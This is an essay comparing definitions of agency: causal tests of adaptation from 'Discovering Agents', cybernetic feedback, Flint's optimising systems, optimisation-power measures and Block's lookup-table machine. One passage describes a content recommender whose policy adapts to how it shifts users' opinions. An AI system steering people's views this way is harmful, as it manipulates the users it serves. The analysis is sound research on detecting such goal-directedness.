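We can now interfere with the mouse in two ways. We can pick it up during one run and put it down on the left, which changes *X* but not *X̃*, or we can salt the ice before the runs begin, which changes *X̃*. The mouse can adapt its policy to the salt but not to being picked up, because by then it has already chosen. Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining that the mouse faces the same situation many times and can learn only from earlier runs. A change to a mechanism then lasts through every run, and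 we read off the mouse's decision rule once its behaviour has settled.

People who build causal models usually assume that mechanisms are independent of one another. For example, air temperature depends on altitude in the same way in every country. Kenton and colleagues look for exceptions to this assumption, because a mechanism that changes when another mechanism changes may belong to an agent.

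### The mouse on the ice

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which tries to go left or right. It reaches the square it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse cannot see the cheese before choosing. If it tries to go right, it can succeed by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

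*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

If it tries to go left, it succeeds with probability 0.30, so it should go right. The table shows what happens when we change the ice or the cheese.

| Chance of keeping its footing (*p*) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (*q*) | Success if it tries right | Success if it tries left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
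| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |

If we move most of the cheese to the left and the mouse learns of it, its decision rule reverses. The rule also reverses if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. The advantage of going right is (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), which changes sign whenever one of the two probabilities crosses one half. An experimenter who only lowered *q* from 0.9 to 0.6 would see no change in the rule and might wrongly conclude that the mouse was not an agent.

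### From adaptation to decisions and goals

The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse wants only the cheese. To tell ends from means, Kenton and colleagues first find out which variables affect which. For every pair, they vary one variable while holding all the rest fixed, and draw an arrow if the other responds. They then put each arrow between mechanisms, say from *W̃* to *Ṽ*, through two tests. The arrow is *terminal* if

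1. *Ṽ* still responds to *W̃* after we stop *W* from affecting anything else;
2. *Ṽ* no longer responds to *W̃* after we stop *V* from affecting anything else.

The arrow from the rule for getting cheese, *Ũ*, to the decision rule, *D̃*, is terminal because it passes both tests. It passes the first automatically, since getting cheese has no further effects in this model. In the second, we put the mouse on a random square whatever it does. Its choice then makes no difference, so it has no reason to respond when we move the cheese.

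The arrow from the ice to the decision rule fails the first test. If the mouse has the same chance of cheese wherever it ends up, its decision rule no longer depends on the ice.

The algorithm labels a variable a decision if a terminal arrow runs into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow runs out of it. Here *D* is a decision and *U* is the utility it serves, while *X* is neither. The second test matters because some rules change together for no purpose. Suppose reprogramming a heater also disrupts a clock on the same circuit. The clock would still be disrupted if we disconnected it from everything it affects, so the algorithm doesn't label its behaviour a decision.

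If terminal arrows connect several decisions and utilities, the algorithm assigns them all to one agent. It sometimes finds more than one agent in a single machine. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, a "critic" estimates the reward for each action and an "actor" picks the action with the highest estimate. If we change how actions affect the world, the critic's estimates change, but the actor's rule changes only if those estimates do. The algorithm therefore finds two agents with different goals, or only one if we choose coarser variables. Someone who treated the critic as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

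Kenton and colleagues also use adaptation to test what a system is trying to influence. One proposal for making a content recommender safer was to train it on the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. They point out that developers usually build such a model from past clicks. If people began to react differently to recommended content, the predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. The recommender would therefore be adapting to how it influences people, as we would expect if it were trying to influence them.

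### What the theorem assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure labels every variable correctly under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's.
2. Every agent chooses the best policy open to it, whatever the experimenters change.
3. An agent that is indifferent between policies always breaks the tie in the same way.
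4. Only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects.
5. Experimenters can make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like.

The theorem assumes a system whose decisions and utilities are already settled and shows that the experiments would recover them, so it cannot be used to determine whether a wasp makes decisions at all. The result also depends heavily on the fourth assumption, which rules out false positives by stipulation.

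Kenton and colleagues discuss two cases where the first assumption fails. If a robot helps a human and both have the same utility, the algorithm treats them as one agent. The algorithm can also miss an agent that gains from its policy but not from any particular action. For example, a shopkeeper may gain nothing by prosecuting a thief after the theft, even though his known rule of always prosecuting keeps thieves away. His decision has no direct effect on his own utility, so the algorithm would wrongly classify it as a chance variable.

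No real creature meets the second assumption, since none always finds the best policy and the model allows no time for learning. The algorithm can still detect a system that usually improves its policy after a change, because detecting a decision requires only some change that the system notices and that alters what it should do. Under these weaker conditions, however, the algorithm may also mislabel some things as decisions.

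The fifth assumption is the hardest to meet outside a computer simulation. For example, nobody can make a whole market respond to a corporation in any way they like. The number of experiments is also a problem. In a forum post announcing the paper, also titled *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton (zac_kenton, 2022) guessed that this number would grow with the square of the number of variables. His estimate accounts for every pair of variables, but the algorithm as written may also try every combination of settings for the other variables. With twenty yes-or-no variables, there are about 262,000 combinations for each pair. His co-author Tom Everitt replied in the comments that the work is mainly valuable for clarifying concepts and that whether anyone can run the algorithm is almost irrelevant, which is a fair defence of a definition but not of a method for finding agents.

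### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, and leaves it on as the room gets colder. Since the thermostat's policy doesn't adapt, Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is not an agent. However, if its designers had known the heater would cool the room, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat *together with its creation process* is an agent.

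"Discovering Agents" also holds that most policies learned by reinforcement learning are not agents, although the process that trains them is. For example, a program trained in the mouse's world might learn always to go right. If we freeze its policy after training and then move the cheese, the program keeps going right, and its success rate falls from 0.70 to 0.30. If we retrain it, it learns to go left.

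Kenton and colleagues admit that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. The example of a rubber plug with exactly the same shape as the rock in the pipe gives this view some support. Neither object will ever adapt, and no test of what they do now could distinguish them, but someone would have cut a bigger plug if the pipe had been wider.

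But nobody thinks the plug is an agent. Only the person who cut it adapts, and adding the plug to the person doesn't give us a second agent. The same is true of a thermostat and its designers. The philosopher Fred Dretske likewise separated the purposes that designers give a device from purposes of its own. So the defence explains why a thermostat looks purposeful, but it doesn't show that the thermostat has any agency beyond its designers'.

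The definition works better for machine learning, where training shapes the policy without an engineer choosing each action. Even there, the trained program may have a different goal from the one that training promotes. A program that always goes right could have learned to seek cheese or to seek the right-hand square, and both goals lead to the same choice while most of the cheese is on the right. Retraining it with the cheese on the left shows that training favours getting cheese, but not which goal the original program had.

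Living things raise the same problem on a larger scale. In the comments on the forum post, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Everitt answered that humans would have different reflexes if they had evolved in a different world, so a reflex reflects a decision by evolution, and he said the same about the ant. By that reasoning, the shape of a kneecap also reflects a decision by evolution. Everitt then suggested, in what he described as half-developed thoughts, a narrower category of "proper agents", whose agency isn't merely inherited from evolution, design or training. A human would qualify, because people can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant probably wouldn't quite. This narrower category is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by an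 agent.

One way to develop this idea is to ask how quickly a system adapts. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, a later post from the same research group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues contrast a person who feels cold and puts on a coat with a species that grows warmer fur over many generations. They borrow four levels from Dennett, which distinguish creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning or by learning from others. They also propose measuring how well a system adapts by its regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best policy. After the cheese moves, the mouse gets 0.4 of a piece less per run than it would under the best policy, until it changes direction. If this takes 20 runs, its total regret is 8 pieces, while a frozen program's regret keeps growing.

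This at least turns a yes-or-no verdict into a matter of degree, which answers one of the two complaints that MacDermott and colleagues make in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* about the original definition. The other is that a person has to label each variable as object-level or mechanism by hand. Carey, who made the same complaint, thought the definition worked well on tidy diagrams, but that we can apply it to a physical system only if we already know what the system's policy is. He doubted that there is an objectively right way to say what the policy is.

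Everitt agreed that the formalism depends on this division, but pointed to a way to derive it. Suppose a program repeatedly picks one of several slot machines, and each payout affects its next choice. In a diagram of two rounds, this effect is an ordinary causal arrow from the first payout to the second choice. If we leave out the first round's choice and payout, and treat the rules for both rounds as one, the effect becomes an arrow from the mechanism for payouts to the mechanism for choices. The derivation works when everyone agrees where one round ends and the next begins, but it is less helpful for a creature that does something only once.

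### When a language model changes its plan

Developers usually stop adjusting a language model's parameters before they release it, so a released model seems to be a frozen policy. Suppose such a model is directing a delivery van, and someone tells it that the bridge on its route has closed. If it picks another route, has it adapted?

We could define the model's policy as its response to every possible text. The news about the bridge is then just more text, and the policy stays the same. We could also define the policy as the plan the model follows once it has read its instructions, in which case the news has changed the policy.

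The first description would also rule out humans as agents. If a policy covers every possible history of inputs, a human driver's policy never changes either, because it already includes her reaction to the news. Yet Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because humans usually change their behaviour when they learn that their actions have new consequences, and they mention natural language as an easy way to inform people of this. If the driver counts as adapting when she responds to a sentence about a bridge, a model that responds in the same way should count as adapting too.

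The second description can seem too broad if we test it by moving the cheese. A program that always steps towards the cheese it detects will turn round, but this is an ordinary response to an input, like a thermostat's response to a cold room. A better test is to leave the cheese where it is and reverse the controls, so that the command "left" moves the program right. The program will then move away from the cheese for as long as we let it. A language model can start giving the opposite commands if someone tells it about the reversal or after its first few moves go wrong.

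People who accept the definition still disagree about how much agency language models have. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on the definition by requiring actions directed at an objective, a model of how actions lead to outcomes, and behaviour that adapts when that model changes. It credits language models with only the lowest kind of adaptation, because they adjust to a conversation without changing their parameters. It ranks a robotic gripper higher if the gripper updates its parameters when part of it stops responding well. *Agency from a causal perspective* puts language models on what is probably the highest of Dennett's four levels, because people can teach them things in the prompt. The first ranking depends on what changes inside the system, and the second on where the lesson comes from. The definition doesn't require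 a particular internal change or a particular source for the lesson, so a new plan counts as adaptation even if the parameters stay the same.

The reason the plan changed matters. We could tell the model that the bridge has closed but that another van has already delivered the parcel. If it still works out a new route, it may be reacting to the words "bridge closed" rather than to the closure's effect on the delivery. Arghal and colleagues' maze with the useless key was a similar experiment. In some runs the model still fetched the key, which, by the first test for a terminal arrow, is some evidence that it was treating the key as an end in itself.

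### Habits, rituals and changes that nobody notices

People don't always adapt either. A man who has driven to work along the same road for thirty years might hear on the radio that it has closed and still turn onto it the next morning. His driving that morning fails the test, but most people would still call him an agent, and he would say that he was going to work.

The best reply is to treat his habit as a frozen policy and the man as the process that created it. He formed the habit because the road led to work, and he would have formed another if it hadn't. A thermostat is separate from its designers, but the habit and whatever can change it belong to the same person, so appealing to a creation process gives the right answer here. It gives a worse answer for someone who can no longer change the habit. If a man still goes to wind a clock every night, years after his family sold it, and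 nothing anyone says will stop him, the definition treats this part of his behaviour like the thermostat's. That seems harsh, but ordinary judgement about compulsions is also uncertain.

A system may also fail to adapt because it cannot detect the change. Suppose a woman takes a tablet every morning for her blood pressure, and one month the pharmacy supplies tablets that look the same but contain no drug. She keeps taking them. She still counts as an agent if she would stop once her doctor told her about the mistake, because the algorithm draws an arrow if *any* change to a mechanism makes the policy respond. A negative result is therefore never quite final, since the system might have responded to some other change.

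The thermostat's sensor registers that the room gets colder whenever the rewired heater is on, but its rule stays the same after any number of cold nights. Its failure to adapt therefore can't be excused in the same way, as a lack of information about the rewiring.

A harder case comes from *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a paper on how people revise mistaken beliefs about causes. An imaginary tribe performs a ritual before every sunrise, convinced that a goddess would otherwise keep the sun down. They have never missed a day, so every sunrise fits their theory, and they never learn that the ritual does nothing. They would behave the same way if it began to work, so an observer could watch them for centuries without seeing them adapt.

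Yet the tribe acts for a reason, even if the reason rests on a false belief. The definition can account for this, but only through an experiment nobody could perform. Suppose the sun rose only on days when the tribe skipped the ritual. After a week of darkness, they might well try something else. Measures based on what an action actually achieves give such people, like the rain dancer, a score of zero. We get a better answer by asking what people would do if their actions had different effects, provided we consider effects far removed from the real ones.

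### The future influencing the past

The ordinary arrows in the mouse's diagram follow the order of events: the mouse chooses, moves, and gets the cheese or doesn't. The arrows between mechanisms run the other way, from the cheese to the choice. Kenton and colleagues link this to an idea from Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who writes in *Saving Time* (2021) that "agency is time travel", because an agent models the consequences of its actions and chooses on that basis, so in a sense the consequence causes the action that comes before it.

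No influence travels backwards in time. The mouse still heads right on a day when the cheese is on the left, so the actual outcome can't have caused that choice. In Garrabrant's own solution, an abstract model of the consequences comes first, then the choice, then the consequences themselves. The mouse's backward arrow has a similar explanation, since the mechanism *Ũ* represents a pattern that holds across all the runs, and the mouse learned that pattern from the earlier ones.

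The two accounts agree about the mouse if it plans ahead, but they differ over systems that adapt without predicting anything. Natural selection can change a species' behaviour when the effects of that behaviour change, although selection involves no model of the future. Kenton and colleagues' definition covers this case, while Garrabrant's description excludes it because it requires a model. He also thinks standard causal diagrams can't yet represent his account. An abstract summary of an event depends on the event's details, so the arrow in a diagram would run from the details to the summary, but he needs the summary to come first.

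### The eight test cases

Kenton and colleagues give the verdicts on thermostats and humans themselves. The rest of the table applies their test.

| System | A change in what its actions do | Alone | With its creation process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | None available, since it has only one possible output | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Thermostat | The heater cools the room | Not an agent | Agent, through its designers |
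| Bacterium | Swimming and turning swap their effects | Probably not an agent | Agent, through evolution |
| Sphex wasp | Checking the burrow makes the caterpillar move | Not an agent in this routine | Agent, through evolution |
| AlphaZero | The rules of chess change | Partly adapts | Agent, through training |
| Corporation | Customers care more about price | Agent | Agent |
| Language model | Someone closes a bridge and tells it | Agent, if a new plan is a new policy | Agent |
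| Human | The barber's shop closes | Agent | Agent |

The wasp is the only animal here on which people have run such an experiment. When someone moves her caterpillar each time she goes inside to check the burrow, checking has the new effect of making her start again. A wasp that adapted would drag the caterpillar straight in, but she keeps checking after dozens of interruptions. This shows only that one routine is rigid, since she might adapt in other parts of her life.

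AlphaZero is a mixed case. Its search computes positions from the rules of the game, so it would find some good moves if someone supplied new rules. But its network would still evaluate positions by what won under the old rules until it was retrained.

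## Systems that reliably reach a target state

Kenton and colleagues change the effects of a system's actions and check whether its policy changes, so they have to identify the system before they can test it. An older approach is to start from a result in the world, such as a room that stays at 20 degrees however often someone opens a window, and ask whether something keeps steering events towards that result. We can ask this without knowing what that something is.

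### Purpose as feedback

The approach grew out of wartime engineering. As Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they later wrote *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a short paper about purpose in general that classifies only a thing's behaviour, regardless of what the thing is made of.

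"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) calls behaviour *active* if the object itself supplies the energy for it, and *passive* if it does not, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if we can interpret it as aiming at a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to something else. The paper admits that this definition is vague and relies on examples. A clock runs in an orderly way but isn't purposeful, because it isn't moving towards any final condition. A gun serves its owner's purposes but isn't purposeful in itself, because the owner could just as well fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful in itself.

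The torpedo works by *negative feedback*. Signals from the target show how far off course it is, and it turns so as to reduce the error. Suppose a heating and cooling system removes a fraction *k* of the gap between the room's temperature and the setting every minute. If *e*ₜ is the gap after *t* minutes, then

*e*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *k*) · *e*ₜ.

With *k* = 0.5, a gap of 4 degrees shrinks to 2, then 1, then 0.5. With *k* = 2.5, the same gap becomes −6, then 9, then −13.5, because every correction overshoots by more than the last. The gap closes only if *k* lies between 0 and 2. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed similar overshooting in patients with damage to the cerebellum. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

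"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) reserves the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by error, meaning the difference between the system's current state and its goal. The error exists in the present, so this definition doesn't require the future to affect the past. The paper also distinguishes an amoeba, which follows whatever attracts it, from a cat, which runs to where the mouse is going to be.

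The condition about energy excludes a falling stone, but it also excludes some behaviour that people would ordinarily call purposeful. Rosenblueth and colleagues class a bird's soaring flight as passive because the energy comes from the air, so a vulture searching for food would have no purpose while it soared.

In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that used feedback to change its own settings. It had four connected units, each with a needle that moved in response to electric currents from the others. If a needle strayed too far from the centre, a switch in that unit changed the unit's settings at random, and kept changing them until the needles settled. Each switch had 25 positions, so the machine had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations to try.

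If someone reversed a wire, so that a current which used to push a needle back now pushed it away, the homeostat searched for settings that worked with the new wiring. An ordinary thermostat with a rewired heater goes on cooling the room every cold night. By Kenton and colleagues' test, then, the homeostat is closer to being an agent than the thermostat is, although all it ever does is keep four needles near the centre. (Ashby also helped to prove the good regulator theorem, which concerns whether such a machine must contain a model of what it controls.)

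### Persistence and plasticity

Philosophers of science tried to state what torpedoes, homeostats and animals have in common. Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950 and Ernest Nagel after him looked for a property that a system could have whether it was a person, a plant or a machine. Nagel settled on two signs of a goal:

- *plasticity*: the system can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points;
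- *persistence*: within limits, the system adjusts when something threatens to keep it from the goal.

His standard example was the blood of mammals, which stays at about 90 per cent water. If the animal drinks, its kidneys remove more water from the blood, and if it sweats, its muscles release more water into the blood.

A marble in a bowl also has both properties. It reaches the bottom from any side, and if you push it away it comes back. Nagel accepted that, without a further condition, "well nigh all processes" that settle into an equilibrium would have goals. Following Sommerhoff, he added that the variables governing the system must be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau tried several versions of this condition and some alternatives, and found a counterexample to each.

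| Proposed extra condition | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band meets it, because the temperature changes the band's length |
| At least two independent forces restore the state | A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath meets it |
| The restoring forces work in coordination | Kidneys and muscles fail it, because each responds to the blood separately |
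| The restoring forces are independent of the disturbing ones | Any working regulator fails it, because its corrections match the disturbances |
| They are independent except where the system's own structure links them | The marble meets it, because breaking the bowl removes the link |
| The link between disturbance and correction is complex and indirect | A sufficiently elaborate pendulum meets it |

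For the last row, Bedau imagines a pendulum that hangs from another pendulum, over an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, with a rubber band whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. This system is very complicated, but it isn't trying to do anything.

Bedau concludes that goal-directed behaviour must also involve value. The marble's return to the bottom of the bowl benefits nobody. If an animal had an organ like a marble in a bowl and used it to keep its balance, the physics would be the same, but the marble's movements would serve a goal because the animal benefits from them. A plant can also benefit from water because it has interests of its own. The vortex in a draining bath needs water to continue, but it has no interests and so cannot benefit.

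The balance organ is a good example, but I doubt that a goal must benefit anyone.

 

People can have goals that harm them, as when two families pursue a feud that ruins them both. The proposal also requires knowing which things have interests, which is hardly easier than knowing which things have goals.

### Searching for something that isn't there

In 1959, Israel Scheffler raised the different objection that a search may aim at something that does not exist. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a salmon swimming back to the stream where it hatched, after the stream has dried up. The salmon seems to have a goal, but a stream that no longer exists can't provide signals to correct the salmon's course.

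One reply is that animals don't need signals from the goal itself. *Mistakes in action*, a paper on goals in biology, proposes that markers of a goal start and stop the actions directed at it. For example, the smell of mouse can keep a cat waiting at a hole even if there is no mouse inside. This explains how the cat can be mistaken, but we still need a reason to say that it wants the mouse and not the smell.

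Okasha discusses a similar uncertainty about freshwater plankton, which move up and down during the day. Experiments with artificial light can show that they are keeping the brightness around them constant. Natural selection probably favoured this behaviour for another reason, such as avoiding predators. In a lake, where brightness and danger go together, the plankton persistently return to water that is both dim and safe. Okasha argues that behaviour does not settle what the goal is in such cases, and that it would be better to look for an inner state that represents it.

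### Flint's optimising systems

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Alex Flint revived the older approach without trying to solve the problem of the marble. He defined an *optimising system* using four notions:

- the *configuration space* is the set of all the ways the system could be arranged;
- the *target set* is a small set of these configurations;
- the *basin of attraction* is a larger set, from which the system tends to move into the target set;
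- a *perturbation* is a disturbance that changes the configuration along the way.

Let φₜ(*x*) be the configuration that the system reaches after time *t* if it starts from *x* and nothing disturbs it. For every *x* in the basin *B*, φₜ(*x*) must end up in the target set *T*, which is smaller than *B*. A disturbance that leaves the system inside *B* gives it a new starting point in *B*, so the system still reaches *T*.

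Flint illustrates this with a program that finds the square root of 2 by improving a guess. One such program repeatedly replaces its guess *x* with

*x* − 0.2*x*(*x*² − 2).

Starting from 1, the guesses run 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, approaching 1.414. If someone overwrites the guess with 1.8, the next two guesses are 1.354 and 1.399, and the program still reaches the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such interference. But overwriting the guess with −1 sends the program towards −1.414, because −1 lies outside the basin.

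The same notions apply to physical things.

| | Ball in a bowl | Growing tree | Person building a house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basin | The ball is anywhere inside the bowl, moving slowly enough to stay there | The plot contains a living seed or tree | The site has a healthy builder, a plan and usable materials |
| Target set | The ball lies at the bottom | The tree is fully grown, whatever its shape | A house matches the plan |
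| Disturbance it survives | A gentle push | The loss of a branch | Someone takes down a wall overnight |
| Disturbance it does not survive | A push over the rim | Fire | The builder's death |

A satellite is not an optimising system in this sense, because after a push it stays in its new orbit. The balls on a billiard table are not an optimising system either, because moving one ball changes where they come to rest.

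Flint accepts the ball in the bowl as a weak case of a system that reliably reaches a target state. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can withstand more disturbances, such as someone putting a barrier in the ball's way. Flint treats the difference between the two systems as one of degree.

How robust a system seems depends on how we describe it. A program that keeps setting a ten-digit binary number to zero has 1,024 possible starting points and one target. With ten more digits, it has about a million starting points and looks like a far stronger optimiser, although it does nothing more interesting. A metal bar also passes the test, because its temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern.

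### Redirecting a system and finding the agent in it

Flint also asks how easily we could redirect a system towards another target. We may need to change only a few bits in a robot's memory to make it move a vase to a different corner of the room. We would have to reshape the bowl to make a ball settle in a different place. A tree is somewhere in between, because we would have to change the DNA in all its cells to give it leaves of another shape.

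Unlike robustness alone, redirectability distinguishes the robot from the ball. However, it doesn't distinguish agents from thermostats, since anyone can redirect a thermostat by turning the dial. It may also count against some clear agents. A stubborn builder who carries on with the original house whatever anyone tells him is harder to redirect than an obliging one who moves to another site when asked, but he is no less an agent.

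Flint's definition of an optimising system includes both what does the steering and what is steered. When a house is being built, the system is the builder, the bricks and the site, which together tend towards a finished house. He includes all of them because he thinks many systems have no separate part that does the optimising. A tree's DNA, for example, does nothing without the rest of the cell. He compares looking for a separate optimiser to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

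This works well for the tree, but we want to say that the builder is an agent and the bricks are not. Flint offers a partial guide to this distinction, which is that small changes to a robot will usually stop it working, whereas the robot can cope with many changes to the vase. But a well-designed robot might have spare parts and backup copies of its program, making the vase the more fragile of the two. Nahas (2025) makes a related complaint about cybernetics in *Organisms as Agents*, arguing that a goal must come from an agent we can ascribe it to, and that accounts based on feedback leave this agent out.

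### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure steering in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). We rank the possible outcomes by how much an agent would prefer them, then ask what share of them are at least as good as the one that occurred. If *n* outcomes out of *N* are at least as good, the optimisation power in bits is

OP = −log₂(*n* / *N*).

Suppose a robot can leave a vase on any of 1,024 squares of floor, and we rank the squares from best to worst. If the vase ends up on the fourth-best square, then *n* is 4 and the share is 1/256, which gives 8 bits. The best square would give 10 bits and the worst would give zero. (Kosoy's measure compares policies rather than outcomes.)

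Counting squares assumes that, without the robot, the vase is equally likely to end up on any of them. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count with a default probability distribution, which can represent what we would expect if nobody acted. If the floor slopes so that a vase left alone slides onto one of the four best squares half the time, the same result scores only 1 bit. The ball's score also depends on the default. Reaching the bottom scores highly compared with a random position in the bowl, but scores nothing compared with where balls in bowls normally end up.

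The measure also needs a preference ranking, and we could invent one to fit any outcome. Any particular series of 30 coin tosses has a probability of about one in a billion, so if we suppose that a mind wanted exactly that series, we would measure its power as 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore requires that describing the mind's goal and power shorten our overall description of events. It doesn't here, because stating the goal takes as many bits as listing the tosses. He also requires that there be no better description without the goal. A coin that always lands heads fails this second test, because "it always lands heads" is a shorter description than one that adds a goal.

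According to Yudkowsky, talk of optimisation is most useful when we can predict a narrow final outcome but not the steps that lead to it. Dennett treats a chess computer as rational for the same reason. On this view, whether a system counts as an optimiser depends on what the observer can predict.

A high score can be evidence against an optimiser, as a commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out. If we know that any optimiser in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome worth 10 bits is evidence that there isn't one, even though the chance of doing that well without one is only 1 in 1,024. Another commenter observed that wealth and power also let people bring about unlikely outcomes, so the score doesn't measure intelligence alone.

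### The bottle cap

Under a simpler definition, a system optimises for something if there is more of that thing than there would be if the system were absent or its parts were in a random order. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that a bottle cap would then be an optimiser, because the water would spill or evaporate without it. But the cap is only a rigid object that somebody made for this purpose. Filan also gave the example of his liver, which isn't trying to increase his bank balance even though he would earn no money if it stopped working.

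Yudkowsky's requirement that no simpler description account for a system's behaviour excludes the bottle cap, because "a rigid object of this shape" explains everything it does. Filan was uneasy with this reply, since a system could be easy to predict from its program and still be an optimiser. The requirement also fails to exclude the liver, which has no short description.

Flint replies that the basin must be larger than the target set. The cap keeps water in the bottle, but if a drop gets out, nothing tends to bring it back. The basin and the target set are therefore the same, so the cap fails this requirement. But the requirement also excludes a guard whose only task is to keep a secret, even if he has spent years outwitting spies. Once the secret is out, he can do nothing to restore it.

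We could try to distinguish the guard from the cap by the range of threats each can handle, since the guard responds to new tricks and anyone can unscrew the cap. This seems right, but it requires a way of counting threats. Some ways of counting would rank a boulder above the guard, because a boulder stays in place through storms and frosts that would drive any guard from his post.

Flint says that the man and the economy together form an optimising system, and that there is no answer in general to whether the liver is the part doing the optimising. Yet Filan's question does seem to have an answer, because the man is trying to make money and his liver is not.

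Filan's later *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes a case in which someone pursues an outcome while making it less likely. Filan imagines playing Go well and trying to win, without knowing that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him. If Filan vanished or began to play badly, Shin would take over and play even better. Filan's side would therefore be more likely to win without him, but he obviously isn't trying to lose. So making an outcome more likely is neither necessary nor sufficient for pursuing it.

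Filan thinks Flint's definition handles this case correctly, at least against a weaker opponent, because the game tends towards a win for Filan's side. But it would still tend towards a win if Filan played at random, since Shin would step in. The definition is right about the room as a whole, but meeting it doesn't establish that Filan is trying to win.

### The eight test cases

The table applies Flint's definition to each system together with its surroundings.

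| System | Target set | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | Lying still on the ground | Weak optimising system |
| Thermostat | A room near the set temperature | Optimising system |
| Bacterium | A position near food | Optimising system, within a short range |
| Sphex wasp | A stocked burrow | Optimising system |
| AlphaZero | A won game | Optimising system against weaker players |
| Corporation | Profit above some level | Optimising system, if we choose the level |
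| Language model | None for a single reply; working code when it can test and revise | Depends on how people use it |
| Human | Shorter hair | Usually an optimising system |

The wasp has a stronger claim to agency under this definition than under the earlier ones. The rigid routine that made her look like a device also makes her persistent. She drags her prey back however often someone moves it, and she finishes the job once the interruptions stop.

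Reaching a target reliably is therefore not enough for agency. The stone, the marble and the metal bar all do so without being agents, and the bar recovers from more kinds of disturbance than many animals do. Requiring more robustness will not exclude the bar unless we also decide which disturbances matter.

Reliably reaching a target state is also not necessary for agency. Okasha points out that much human behaviour shows little persistence, because people often pursue a goal briefly and then change their minds or give up. Others persist and still fail. A commenter on Filan's post imagines Alice, who has spent her life in a room with a button. She loves paintings, and the people outside have given her every reason to believe that the button creates them, but it actually destroys them. Each time she presses it, there are fewer paintings, so anyone who judged her by results would conclude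 that she hated art.

We could say that Alice would reach her target if the world were as she believes it to be. This test correctly counts her and the salmon whose stream has dried up as agents, and it excludes the marble, which has no beliefs about the bowl. But we can apply it only if we can find out what a system believes, and we can't learn what Alice believes from the paintings she destroys.

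## World models and planning inside the agent

Alice presses the button because of what she believes about it, so to understand her we need to know something about what she is thinking. Several definitions of an agent likewise include conditions on a system's internal workings. Some require the system to contain a model of the world, and others require it to choose its actions by a particular procedure. The best-known argument for considering a system's internal workings starts from a machine that behaves perfectly without such a model or procedure.

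### The lookup-table machine

Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. His target is the view that being intelligent, in the sense of being able to think, just is being able to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The argument goes like this:

1. There are only finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour.
2. A large enough team could therefore list all those in which one party always replies sensibly, and store the list in a machine.
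3. At each turn the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly like the present one and types its next sentence. It can then reply sensibly to anything.
4. The machine doesn't think. A programmer thought of every clever remark it makes and wrote it down.
5. So the ability to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and it matters how a system produces its replies.

The argument depends mostly on step 4, which Block supports with the example of a chess cheat. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own intelligence. Block allows that Martians with mechanisms quite different from ours could be intelligent, since his argument rules out only one mechanism.

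The argument also applies to agency. Suppose a table stores what a good planner would do after every possible history of inputs. The table and the planner then have the same policy, so any definition based only on policy must classify them the same way. Even a test of adaptation may not distinguish them, because the table can include what to do after news that a bridge has closed.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block assumes there are roughly 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. If an hour's conversation has a hundred sentences, that gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. The programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each remark, but the questioner's fifty sentences would still give about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

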